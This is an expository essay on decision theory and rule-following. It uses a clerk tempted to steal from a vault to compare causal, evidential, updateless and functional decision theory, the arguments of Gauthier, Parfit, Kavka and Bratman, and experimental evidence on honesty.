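Soares and Fallenstein point out that someone who selects policies can always act just like someone who judges each situation as it comes, by choosing the policy that does so. Someone who judges each situation cannot always copy someone who selects policies, which reverses the opening argument for opportunism. In the vault, the opportunist could copy the honest clerk only by leaving the $5,000, which an opportunist never does when taking it is safe. The person who selects policies has more options, since the opportunist's policy is just one of those they can choose.

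This argument supports choosing policies, but it supports a flat rule only in some circumstances. Someone following the best map in the table takes the $1,000 from anyone who has left the second box empty. If MegaTech could forecast thefts from the vault but not from the stationery cupboard, a selfish clerk would do best to leave the vault alone and empty the cupboard. Never stealing anything would be the best policy if the company could tell only whether a person would ever steal, and fired everyone who would.

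### Acting as the output of a calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, in which people treat their decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would have the best results. They compare a person and a good predictor to two calculators that are both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they must show the same answer. A predictor who works through someone's reasoning in effect runs the same calculation in advance. When a functional decision theorist imagines taking both boxes, they also imagine that the predictor foresaw it and left the second box empty.

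They insist that this does not involve sending signals into the past. It also does not mean treating every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose MegaTech bases its forecasts entirely on where people live, and they are 80% accurate because most employees from one district steal. A clerk's decision about stealing does not affect her address. If she has a 70% chance of keeping her job either way, she can expect $35,000 if she is honest and $38,500 if she steals. The 52.4% figure therefore applies only to forecasts that would have been different if her policy were different. A real employer's forecasts may depend on both address and policy, in which case their overall accuracy overstates how much she gains by being honest.

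MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two ideas that functional decision theory combines. One is choosing a whole decision rule without first updating on what one observes. The other is including everything that depends on the same calculation among the results of one's choice. A prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason in exactly the same way shows the difference.

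| Theory | Newcomb's problem, second box opaque | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma with an identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Take both | Take both | Cheat |
| Evidential | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | Take one | Take one | Cheat |
| Functional | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

An updateless causal theorist chooses a policy by its effects and recognizes that the policy has no effect on the twin in the other room. A functional decision theorist reasons that the twin will reach the same conclusion as they do, so either both will cooperate or both will cheat. Updatelessness is enough to explain honesty in the vault, provided that the clerk's policy influences the forecast.

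The second idea has a serious gap. If someone's procedure will lead them to take one box, it is logically impossible for it to lead them to take both. To compare the two choices, they have to imagine a correct calculation with a different answer and decide what else would then be different. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say how a person could discover, even in principle, which things depend on their decision in this way. They think an updateless version of evidential decision theory would probably work equally well, since it needs only ordinary correlations between policies and outcomes.

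### Leaving money in plain sight

The most obvious objection to these theories is that they require people to knowingly accept a loss. The clerk in the vault knows exactly how much she will have if she takes the money and how much she will have if she leaves it, and leaving it gives her less. Leaving the $5,000 violates a principle William MacAskill defends, Guaranteed Payoffs, according to which a person who is certain of the result of each available act should choose the one with the best result.

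Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people inclined to take both boxes rarely get the chance to take the extra money, because in 99 cases out of 100 they will be looking at an empty box. They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to leaving the $1,000, it should be rational to leave it even without having bound oneself. A causal decision theorist can accept the first point but reject the second, because binding oneself in advance changes the forecast and leaving the money behind on the day does not.

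Causal decision theorists also say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. One could just as well invent a predictor who gives $1 million to everyone who picks the alphabetically first option, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a sensible way to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabetical predictor rewards a method of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor rewards people only for what they choose. Anyone who would leave the $1,000 can get the million, whatever their reason. MegaTech similarly fires people who would steal and keeps the others, whatever their reasons for not stealing. This makes its test fairer than the alphabetical one, though it doesn't settle what someone who has already passed the test should do.

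Comparing winnings cannot settle that either. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, is sympathetic to taking one box in the original problem but concludes that no neutral measure shows it does better. Those who choose the best policy win by definition if the measure is the average result before the predictor makes her forecast, while those who take both boxes win by definition if it is the best result available to someone who already sees two full boxes.

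Contests between the theories have the same limitation. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, sets them against each other in a simulation of evolution and argues that functional decision theory also performs well in more traditional games. DiGiovanni cites a contrary result by Bell and colleagues, who showed that, under some assumptions, a common kind of learning program can only settle on taking both boxes. This may be because such programs learn by occasionally trying something at random. If an honest clerk took money at random, no forecaster could have foreseen it, and she would learn that stealing gains her money once she is in the vault. If she then stole more often, the forecasters would learn to expect it, and the company would fire her from the job that gave her access to the vault.

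### How far back to go

Updateless decision theorists judge policies from a person's state of knowledge before she observed anything, and critics ask which state that should be. The answer seems easy in the vault case, because a clerk who hears about the forecasts before Monday can ask what policy she would choose then. It is harder in *counterfactual mugging*, a problem that DiGiovanni and one of his readers discuss.

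A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks for $100. If it lands heads, she pays out $10,000, but only to people who she thinks would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

After it has landed tails, paying means giving away $100 for nothing. An updateless person who judges from before the toss pays anyway.

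The coin could be replaced with a question of fact, such as which of two rivers is longer. If the person learned the answer at school and heard about the predictor's scheme yesterday, they never knew about the scheme without also knowing the answer. To find the policy they would have chosen without knowing the answer, they must imagine a state of mind they never had. It is unclear which other facts they should pretend not to know. If they instead go back to what they believed as a child, they may have to follow a policy based on beliefs they now think absurd.

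A more modest answer is for a person to decide today, using everything they know, which policies to follow from now on, and then keep to them. They then don't have to reconstruct an earlier state of mind. But they lose some of the theory's advantages, because they have no reason to follow a policy that would have helped them only if they had adopted it before some earlier prediction.

### The cost of refusing to learn

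Although critics sometimes object that updateless people ignore evidence, in one sense they do respond to it, because a map can assign a different act to each possible observation. A clerk can plan to be honest if she finds that the forecasts are accurate, and to steal if she finds that they are no better than chance. But she keeps using her original probabilities to compare whole maps. If those probabilities were sensible and covered everything that might come up, she loses nothing on average by keeping them, judged from where she started.

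No real person starts with probabilities like that. Suppose a clerk began her career completely certain that every employer can read minds. No later evidence would change her choice of map. If the forecasts were no better than a coin toss, she would lose an average of $2,500 a year for the rest of her life. A defender can say that she should have started with a more open mind, but she would still have left out some possibilities, and more of them the more complicated the world is, so it is risky to commit forever based on what she happened to think of first.

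Bargaining adds another danger, because learning about the other side can weaken a person's position. Suppose two partners must divide $100, and each demands either $60 or $40. If both demand $60, neither gets anything. A partner who learns that the other has insisted on $60 will accept $40, and someone who foresees this will insist on $60. Each may therefore decide to ignore the other's demand. If each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will settle for $40, demanding $60 looks worth $48 on average, more than the $40 from the lower demand. Both then demand $60 and get nothing. DiGiovanni argues that updateless reasoning does not remove this risk, because two people who each refuse to respond to the other still make their demands blindly.

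Someone might try to avoid this by committing to a fair division and rejecting demands more often the more unfair they are. A partner who considers $50 fair could accept a demand for $60 slightly less than five times in six, so that making the demand yields slightly less than $50 on average. This removes the incentive to be greedy and still lets most deals go through. DiGiovanni replies that it solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone uses the same policy, or if the other side adjusts to it. Someone who has committed to demanding $60 without looking at anyone else's policy will still demand $60.

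### Doing without a new theory

Causal decision theory offers a simpler answer to the vault case, since it already recommends precommitting before Monday, when doing so has good effects. Once the clerk has arranged for a colleague to accompany her, she can't steal on Friday and doesn't have to act against her own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks precommitment provides most of the advantages claimed for the newer theories. He adds that the clerk need not act as an updateless person would in cases where a commitment could not have influenced anyone.

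He also doubts that ordinary life contains many problems like Newcomb's. Soares has argued that such problems are very common, because people constantly reveal in their faces and manner how they make decisions. In one of his examples, a job candidate can impress the interviewer only by being the sort of person who acts boldly. DiGiovanni's causal explanation is that the candidate resolves beforehand to be bold, which makes them more confident, and the interviewer responds to their confidence. Likewise, if considering a theft makes a clerk look shifty, she has an ordinary causal reason to stop considering it.

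Yudkowsky and Soares object that relying on precommitment takes resources and foresight. The hitchhiker may have no way to bind themselves in the desert, and the clerk may not hear about the forecasts until Tuesday. A person who does what they would have wanted to commit to doing needs neither a colleague in the vault nor advance warning.

A causal decision theorist will not bind themselves against another kind of forecast, even when they can. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a stock-trading program and a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that would cost the program's side $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would also harm the blackmailer, who therefore releases it only if confident of being paid. A program that would certainly refuse never faces the demand, but one that judges the case on its merits does, and it pays because $100 million is less than $150 million.

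If the blackmailer has not yet studied the program, a causal reasoner would commit to refusing. But if the blackmailer already has a copy of the original code and bases its forecast on that, the causal reasoner thinks nothing it does now can change the forecast. It expects that committing to refuse would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million if the demand came. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay up to $49 million to avoid being modified to refuse. A functional decision theorist in the same position commits, because it reasons that the copy will make the same choice about committing.

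The closest human parallel is an employer who predicts a clerk's behavior from her old school reports. A causal decision theorist sees no point in the clerk becoming honest now to influence reports that teachers wrote years ago. A functional decision theorist would agree unless the reports reveal how the clerk reasons about the vault today, which few school reports do. The case for going beyond causal decision theory is therefore stronger for programs that others can copy and inspect than for clerks.

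Chris Leong, one of DiGiovanni's readers, says that trying to become a certain kind of person is not the same as being one. This distinction matters more for people. DiGiovanni regards honesty as a habit that people can develop over time and that leads others to trust them. But a clerk who starts on Sunday night may not have the habit by Friday, and the company is forecasting what she will do then.

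## Whether to keep the rule when a safe chance comes

Suppose never stealing was the best policy for a clerk to adopt. Her employer could tell she would not steal, and therefore gave her a job worth $50,000 more to her than any other she could get. Tonight she is alone with $5,000 she could take at no risk. Tomorrow she is leaving the town and everyone who knows her, so her honesty will bring her no further benefit. Philosophers disagree about whether it would still be rational for her to leave the money alone.

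### Rational people and rational acts

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier argued that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that a fully rational person's choices are rational if they express rational dispositions. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls the second claim the Inheritance Principle, because acts inherit their rationality from the character behind them. On this view, if employers read character well enough that being honest leaves the clerk better off, the clerk's honest disposition is rational, and so is leaving the $5,000.

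Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. He uses an example from Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is sensible. But while drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and it is hard to call that rational just because it results from a useful state of mind.

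Gauthier answers that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, and the acts have only bad effects. Darwall argues more convincingly on Gauthier's behalf that the drug gives the man no principle to act on, whereas an honest person follows one.

This answer does not apply to another of Parfit's examples. Two people live on a desert island, and each can read the other's character. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other becomes his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. It was rational for the second man to adopt the principle of ignoring threats, so on Gauthier's original view it is rational for him to refuse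 and die.

Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later added that people need not act on a disposition if they no longer have reason to believe that acquiring it made their lives go better. Parfit then changes the example again so that ignoring threats saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so even under the revised view he should act on it and die over a coconut.

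Gauthier could narrow his claim further and defend only acts that express a disposition that benefits the person at the time of acting. But then he could no longer defend the clerk's honesty tonight. It benefited her when the employer was choosing whom to hire, and it does nothing for her now. If she could become dishonest for ten minutes and be honest again by morning, that would be her best disposition. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, similarly asks why anyone should keep a cooperative disposition after it has led others to cooperate.

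The clerk may be unable to drop her honesty at will, which is partly why people trust her. MacIntosh thinks her behaviour then has two possible explanations. Her honesty may be a mechanism, like a strong habit, that stops her from stealing no matter what she wants. That would explain why she leaves the $5,000, but it would not make leaving it rational. Or her honesty may be a preference, in which case leaving the money is rational because she now cares more about being honest than about having it. MacIntosh thinks the second explanation fits Gauthier's argument better, although it means that she is no longer holding back from doing what she most prefers.

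Gauthier's original argument for his view also has a problem. He began with the ordinary theory that people should choose whatever is best for them, and argued that this theory recommends adopting his. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two conflict. If the ordinary theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support Gauthier's. Darwall shows that Gauthier can avoid this objection by starting from an ideal of the rational person instead of a choice between theories. But Gauthier's ideal person is the one whose dispositions best satisfy their desires. Darwall asks why, if results determine whether a person is rational, they should not also determine whether an act is. Gauthier has no good answer, so he has shown only that honest people do better than opportunists, which Parfit can accept.

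### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) separates the reasons for intending to do something from the reasons for doing it. In his example, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and the money will be in the bank by ten in the morning, after which the person is free not to drink.

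The million dollars is harder to get than it looks. Anyone would accept a day's illness for that much money, and the offer doesn't even require getting ill. But someone who plans to take the money and leave the toxin does not intend to drink it, so the scanner will not detect that intention. Planning to form the intention now and change one's mind after midnight fails for the same reason. Repeatedly muttering "I will drink that toxin" as midnight approaches won't help either.

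The person could precommit to drinking, for example by signing a contract to give everything they own to a political party they dislike if they don't drink. This would work, but the billionaire has ruled it out, along with hypnosis and any other outside incentive. Kavka concludes that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. Here the million dollars gives the person a reason to intend to drink, but they have no reason to actually drink.

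The clerk was in a similar position when she applied for the job. She stood to gain $50,000 by intending never to steal, but if she cared only about money, she would have no reason to pass up $5,000 she could safely steal later. If Kavka is right, a purely selfish applicant who foresees this cannot sincerely intend to be honest, however much the job pays. She can only pretend, or become someone who cares about more than money. Kavka allows for the second option when he says that a promise to oneself could help someone who takes pride in never breaking such promises.

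### Gauthier's second answer

Gauthier thinks that a rational person would drink the toxin. A functional decision theorist would drink it too, because the scanner's reading and the later choice depend on the same reasoning. Gauthier imagines that the billionaire allows precommitment, but that the only way to arrange it is to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube and a timer set to deliver the toxin in the morning. That would be worth doing for a million dollars. He argues that deciding to drink achieves the same result without the night on the couch, so it must be rational too. A critic can agree that it would be best to decide to drink, if one could, and still point out that drinking achieves nothing once morning comes.

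In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that a person should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves them at least as well off as never having made it. Otherwise, the commitment was foolish, and they should do whatever is best from now on. This test replaces his earlier one, which was whether the person's general disposition was the best one to have.

| Commitment | Result of keeping it, compared with never having made it | Gauthier's advice |
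|---|---|---|
| A farmer about to retire to Florida promised to help a neighbour, who has already helped him | Better | Help |
| A buyer promised $100 for something worth more to her, though the seller would have taken $50 | Better | Pay the $100 |
| Someone has received a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin | Better | Drink it |
| Someone promised to attend an unimportant meeting, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for an important interview | Worse | Break the promise |
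| A farmer threatened to let a shared lane go to ruin if his neighbour stopped helping to maintain it, and the neighbour stopped anyway | Worse | Keep maintaining the lane |

The view in the last row improves on his earlier one, which required people to carry out some disastrous threats. On the new test, the clerk should leave the $5,000, because an honest clerk with the job is $50,000 better off than someone who never got it. She should also leave $1 million, or any other amount, because she would never have been near the money without the commitment.

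However, under the test she may steal if the job has turned out badly. Suppose she took this job over another offer and is worse off as a result. Keeping her word then leaves her worse off than if she had never given it, so by the test she should take the money. Employers would be reluctant to hire people whose honesty depended on how well the job turned out.

Gauthier illustrates the problem with a farmer who can promise to return his neighbour's help. The exchange has a 0.8 probability of being worth 8 to the farmer and is otherwise worth nothing. The promise looks worthwhile because the exchange is worth 6.4 on average, while working alone is worth 5. But under the test, he will break the promise if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing to him. His neighbour gains 10 if he returns the help and nothing if he doesn't, so she expects 8 from helping. She refuses because she can get 9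 by working alone.

His solution is to judge policies instead of single promises. If the farmer has a policy of keeping promises even when they turn out badly for him, and has gained from it overall, he should keep this one. A clerk with a policy of honesty towards every employer should likewise stay honest in a disappointing job. But no policy can require an act that would lose someone more than the policy has ever gained them.

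Gauthier's account has a more serious gap when people have made no commitment to anyone. On this account, an earlier act rules out a later one only if the person could not have done the first while intending the second. Someone who intends to steal can't sincerely promise not to, but can still walk into a shop. A traveller who has promised nothing and has no policy against stealing may therefore, on this account, take whatever is safe to take.

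The test also compares the clerk's position with a past she can no longer choose. Committing herself made her $50,000 better off, but she keeps that gain whether or not she steals. Parfit asked why a man should die out of loyalty to a disposition that once saved his life, and the clerk can ask the same about forgoing $5,000. Gauthier replies that people who reason like this cannot make sincere promises, and so lose the benefits of making them. That is a good reason not to be such a person, but it leaves open what follows for a single act. Gauthier concedes that no theory can guarantee that its followers will do best as judged from every point in time.

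### Making the resolution count

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) tries to remove the conflict between the rule and what the person wants. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out, because adopting it changes how they rank the available acts. The clerk prefers $55,000 to $50,000 as sums of money, but having resolved to leave the money, she may still prefer leaving it to taking it. McClennen says his rational person never acts against their preferences among the available acts, so calling that person constrained may be misleading.

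Resolute people save the cost of precommitment. A clerk who foresees temptation and doesn't trust her resolve has to ask a colleague to stay with her. If that costs her $2,000, a resolute clerk ends up $2,000 better off. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains that the later self in McClennen's account has an incentive to honour the earlier resolution when doing so is best for both selves. This works well if the choice is between being resolute and paying for a colleague. But tonight the resolute clerk has already saved the $2,000, and her later self can gain another $5,000 by breaking the resolution.

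So McClennen advises leaving the money, but he can persuade only someone whose preferences have changed. If the clerk resolved to be honest and finds that she still prefers to take the $5,000, he has to say that it would have been more rational to want something else. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, objects to judging preferences by how useful they are. He imagines someone who is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever gain it. That person has reason to try to lose the desire for wealth, but the desire may still be reasonable.

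Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object to the view that only the clerk's ranking on the day of the resolution counts, because it gives too little weight to her agency when she acts, as if she were a machine locked into a plan.

### Plans and regret

The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks a resolution has some authority but doesn't always settle what to do. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005) describes a person who has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner so that they can work afterwards. Halfway through dinner, they would rather have a second glass, just this once, but after dinner they will again think one glass was better.

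People make plans because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with themselves. Plans could not serve these purposes if people reconsidered them at every opportunity, so Bratman thinks there is a weak presumption in favour of sticking to them. If a person does reconsider and finds another option better, they should normally take it, and ignoring that judgement would be "policy worship", his version of Smart's rule worship. A drinker tempted by a second glass is different because they know they will later regret having it and will be glad if they refuse, and this anticipated regret can disqualify their present judgement that having it is better.

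On this view, someone who has already received the million dollars should not drink the toxin. They would have no reason to be glad they drank it at the end of the day, and they would have nothing to regret if they didn't. The clerk should leave the $5,000 if she is having a moment of greed and will be ashamed tomorrow. But if she has thought it over calmly and will enjoy the money without regret, Bratman's argument gives her no reason to leave it.

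Regret can also support theft. A miser who leaves the $5,000 may regret it for the rest of his life, and he would have been glad to have taken it. If his policy is to take all safe money and he feels a passing scruple, he should overcome it. Bratman also argues that a general policy organises a person's life over time and so represents the person better than a momentary urge does. This doesn't exclude the miser either, because Bratman's theory is about willpower, and an opportunist may have plenty of willpower and organise his life around stealing only when it is safe.

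### When today's exception predicts tomorrow's

Some reasons to keep a rule look forward from the moment of choice. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people resist temptation by treating each choice as a test of how they will choose on similar occasions. He starts from the finding that the value people place on a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. A simple formula for this is

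value = A / (1 + 0.5 × D)

where A is the size of the reward and D is the delay in days. Faced with 50 now or 100 in three days, a person values the second at 100 / 2.5 = 40 and takes the 50. Suppose now that the same choice will come up five times, five days apart, and that the person expects to make it the same way each time.

| Days until the choice | Value today of taking 50 at once | Value today of waiting for 100 |
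|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 15 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Total | 83.0 | 91.3 |

Waiting is now worth more, although today's rewards haven't changed. Ainslie calls this *bundling*. Two choices are not enough here (60.0 for waiting against 64.3 for not waiting), and three are barely enough. Bundling doesn't change the choice of people who discount by the same percentage every day, because they prefer the same option in every row.

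The calculation assumes that today's choice determines all the later ones. If waiting today only makes waiting more likely on later occasions, it gives up 10 today for a share of the 18.3 that waiting would gain later. Waiting today is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of waiting on each later occasion by more than about 55 percentage points.

Today's choice also has to cause the rise in that chance. In *Planning and Temptation*, an earlier essay, Bratman objected that today's choice may only be evidence of what someone will do later. If so, waiting for the sake of the later rewards is like taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Ainslie can answer that a person's expectations affect their later choices. Someone who has just given in has less reason to hold out next time, because they no longer expect holding out to lead to anything.

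This is a good reason for many people to refuse a safe theft, but only if the thefts would be bad for them in the long run. If each safe theft is worth $80 once the thief has counted everything, five of them are worth $400, and bundling them makes stealing look better. Bundling favours honesty when a safe theft today leads to risky ones later. In the first example, a risky theft lost $400 on average. If five risky chances lie ahead, today's $80 isn't worth taking if doing so raises the thief's chance of taking each one by more than 4 percentage points.

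A ban on stealing is easier to enforce than a rule that allows safe thefts, so breaking it sets a clearer precedent. Someone who has never stolen knows that the first theft will change how they see themselves. Someone who never misjudges the risk doesn't need that warning, because for them one safe theft predicts only more safe thefts.

### Rules that become compulsive

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a formal model of such rules in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004). People in the model do not know exactly how strong their will is, and they remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their willpower by their past behaviour. A lapse makes them think they are weak, and they then see less point in resisting next time. The fear of setting a bad precedent gives even a fairly weak-willed person a reason to resist today.

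The same fear can stop people from making exceptions that would be good for them. Suppose a dieter has an excellent reason to eat cake at her daughter's wedding, and eating it would be worth 10 to her. If she later forgets the reason, she will think she lapsed and lose self-control worth 40. She should refuse unless she is at least 75% sure of remembering. If she is only 50% sure, she would lose 20 on average to gain 10, so she doesn't eat it.

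If she reasons this way on ten such occasions, she gives up 100 to protect 40. Bénabou and Tirole use their model to explain how people can end up with excessively rigid rules, and give miserliness, workaholism and anorexia as examples. Someone with a rule against stealing could similarly refuse to borrow a neighbour's ladder in an emergency because they no longer trust themselves with any exception.

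Better memory would help, and so would writing down an exception beforehand. Someone who knew their own will exactly and remembered every motive would not need to protect their opinion of themselves, so this reason for keeping the rule would disappear, along with its drawbacks.

### What people do when nobody can catch them

Experimenters can test honesty by asking people to roll a die or toss a coin in private and paying them according to what they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the experimenters can compare the reports with how often each result should come up.

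In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi paid participants in Switzerland one franc for each point they reported rolling on a die, except that a six earned nothing. About 35% reported a five and 27% a four, when each should have come up 17% of the time. Only 6.4% reported a six. Honest participants should roll a six a sixth of the time, so if nobody willing to lie reported one, about 39% of the participants were honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that about 20% lied as much as they could. Others lied only partly, for example by claiming a four.

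Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They scored the results on a scale from 0, if everyone reported honestly, to 1, if everyone claimed the highest payment. The average was 0.23, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a coin toss that paid only for heads, that score would mean that about 62% of people claimed heads, and that about 23% of those who tossed tails lied.

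Raising the payment made little difference to these results, even though the largest payments were hundreds of times the smallest. Some groups hardly lied at all. When Abeler, Anke Becker and Armin Falk telephoned people at home in Germany and offered them €15 for reporting that a coin toss came up tails, only about 44% reported tails, less than the 50% expected by chance.

*The Truth About Lies* (2019), by Philipp Gerlach, Kinneret Teodorescu and Ralph Hertwig, covers 565 experiments and includes other kinds of task. It also finds a good deal of honesty, but more dishonesty in laboratories than in the field. Unlike Abeler and colleagues, it finds the size of the reward matters. There are substantial signs of publication bias, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

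People who cared only about money and trusted the privacy of the experiment would all claim the highest payment, but most people don't. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond compared many possible explanations with the evidence and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive would explain partial lies, since reporting a four looks less suspicious than reporting a five. So even when nobody can prove a lie, some people still protect their reputation, or perhaps their opinion of themselves.

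None of this shows that Gauthier is right about the clerk. If people dislike lying, telling the truth may be what they most want to do, and Parfit could call it rational without accepting the Inheritance Principle. Even an opportunist should not lie to gain $5 if he would give up $10 to avoid the shame. Some participants may also be following habits from ordinary life, where lies are often discovered, or may doubt that the experimenters can't check. The sums are also small, and misreporting a die roll to a researcher is very different from taking $5,000 from an employer.

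Larger and more realistic experiments would not settle the dispute. They could show that honest people earn more over their lives because others trust them, but Parfit already accepts that an honest disposition can be the best one to have. He and Gauthier could agree on what the clerk will do and what will happen to her as a result, and still disagree about whether she has a good reason to leave the money.
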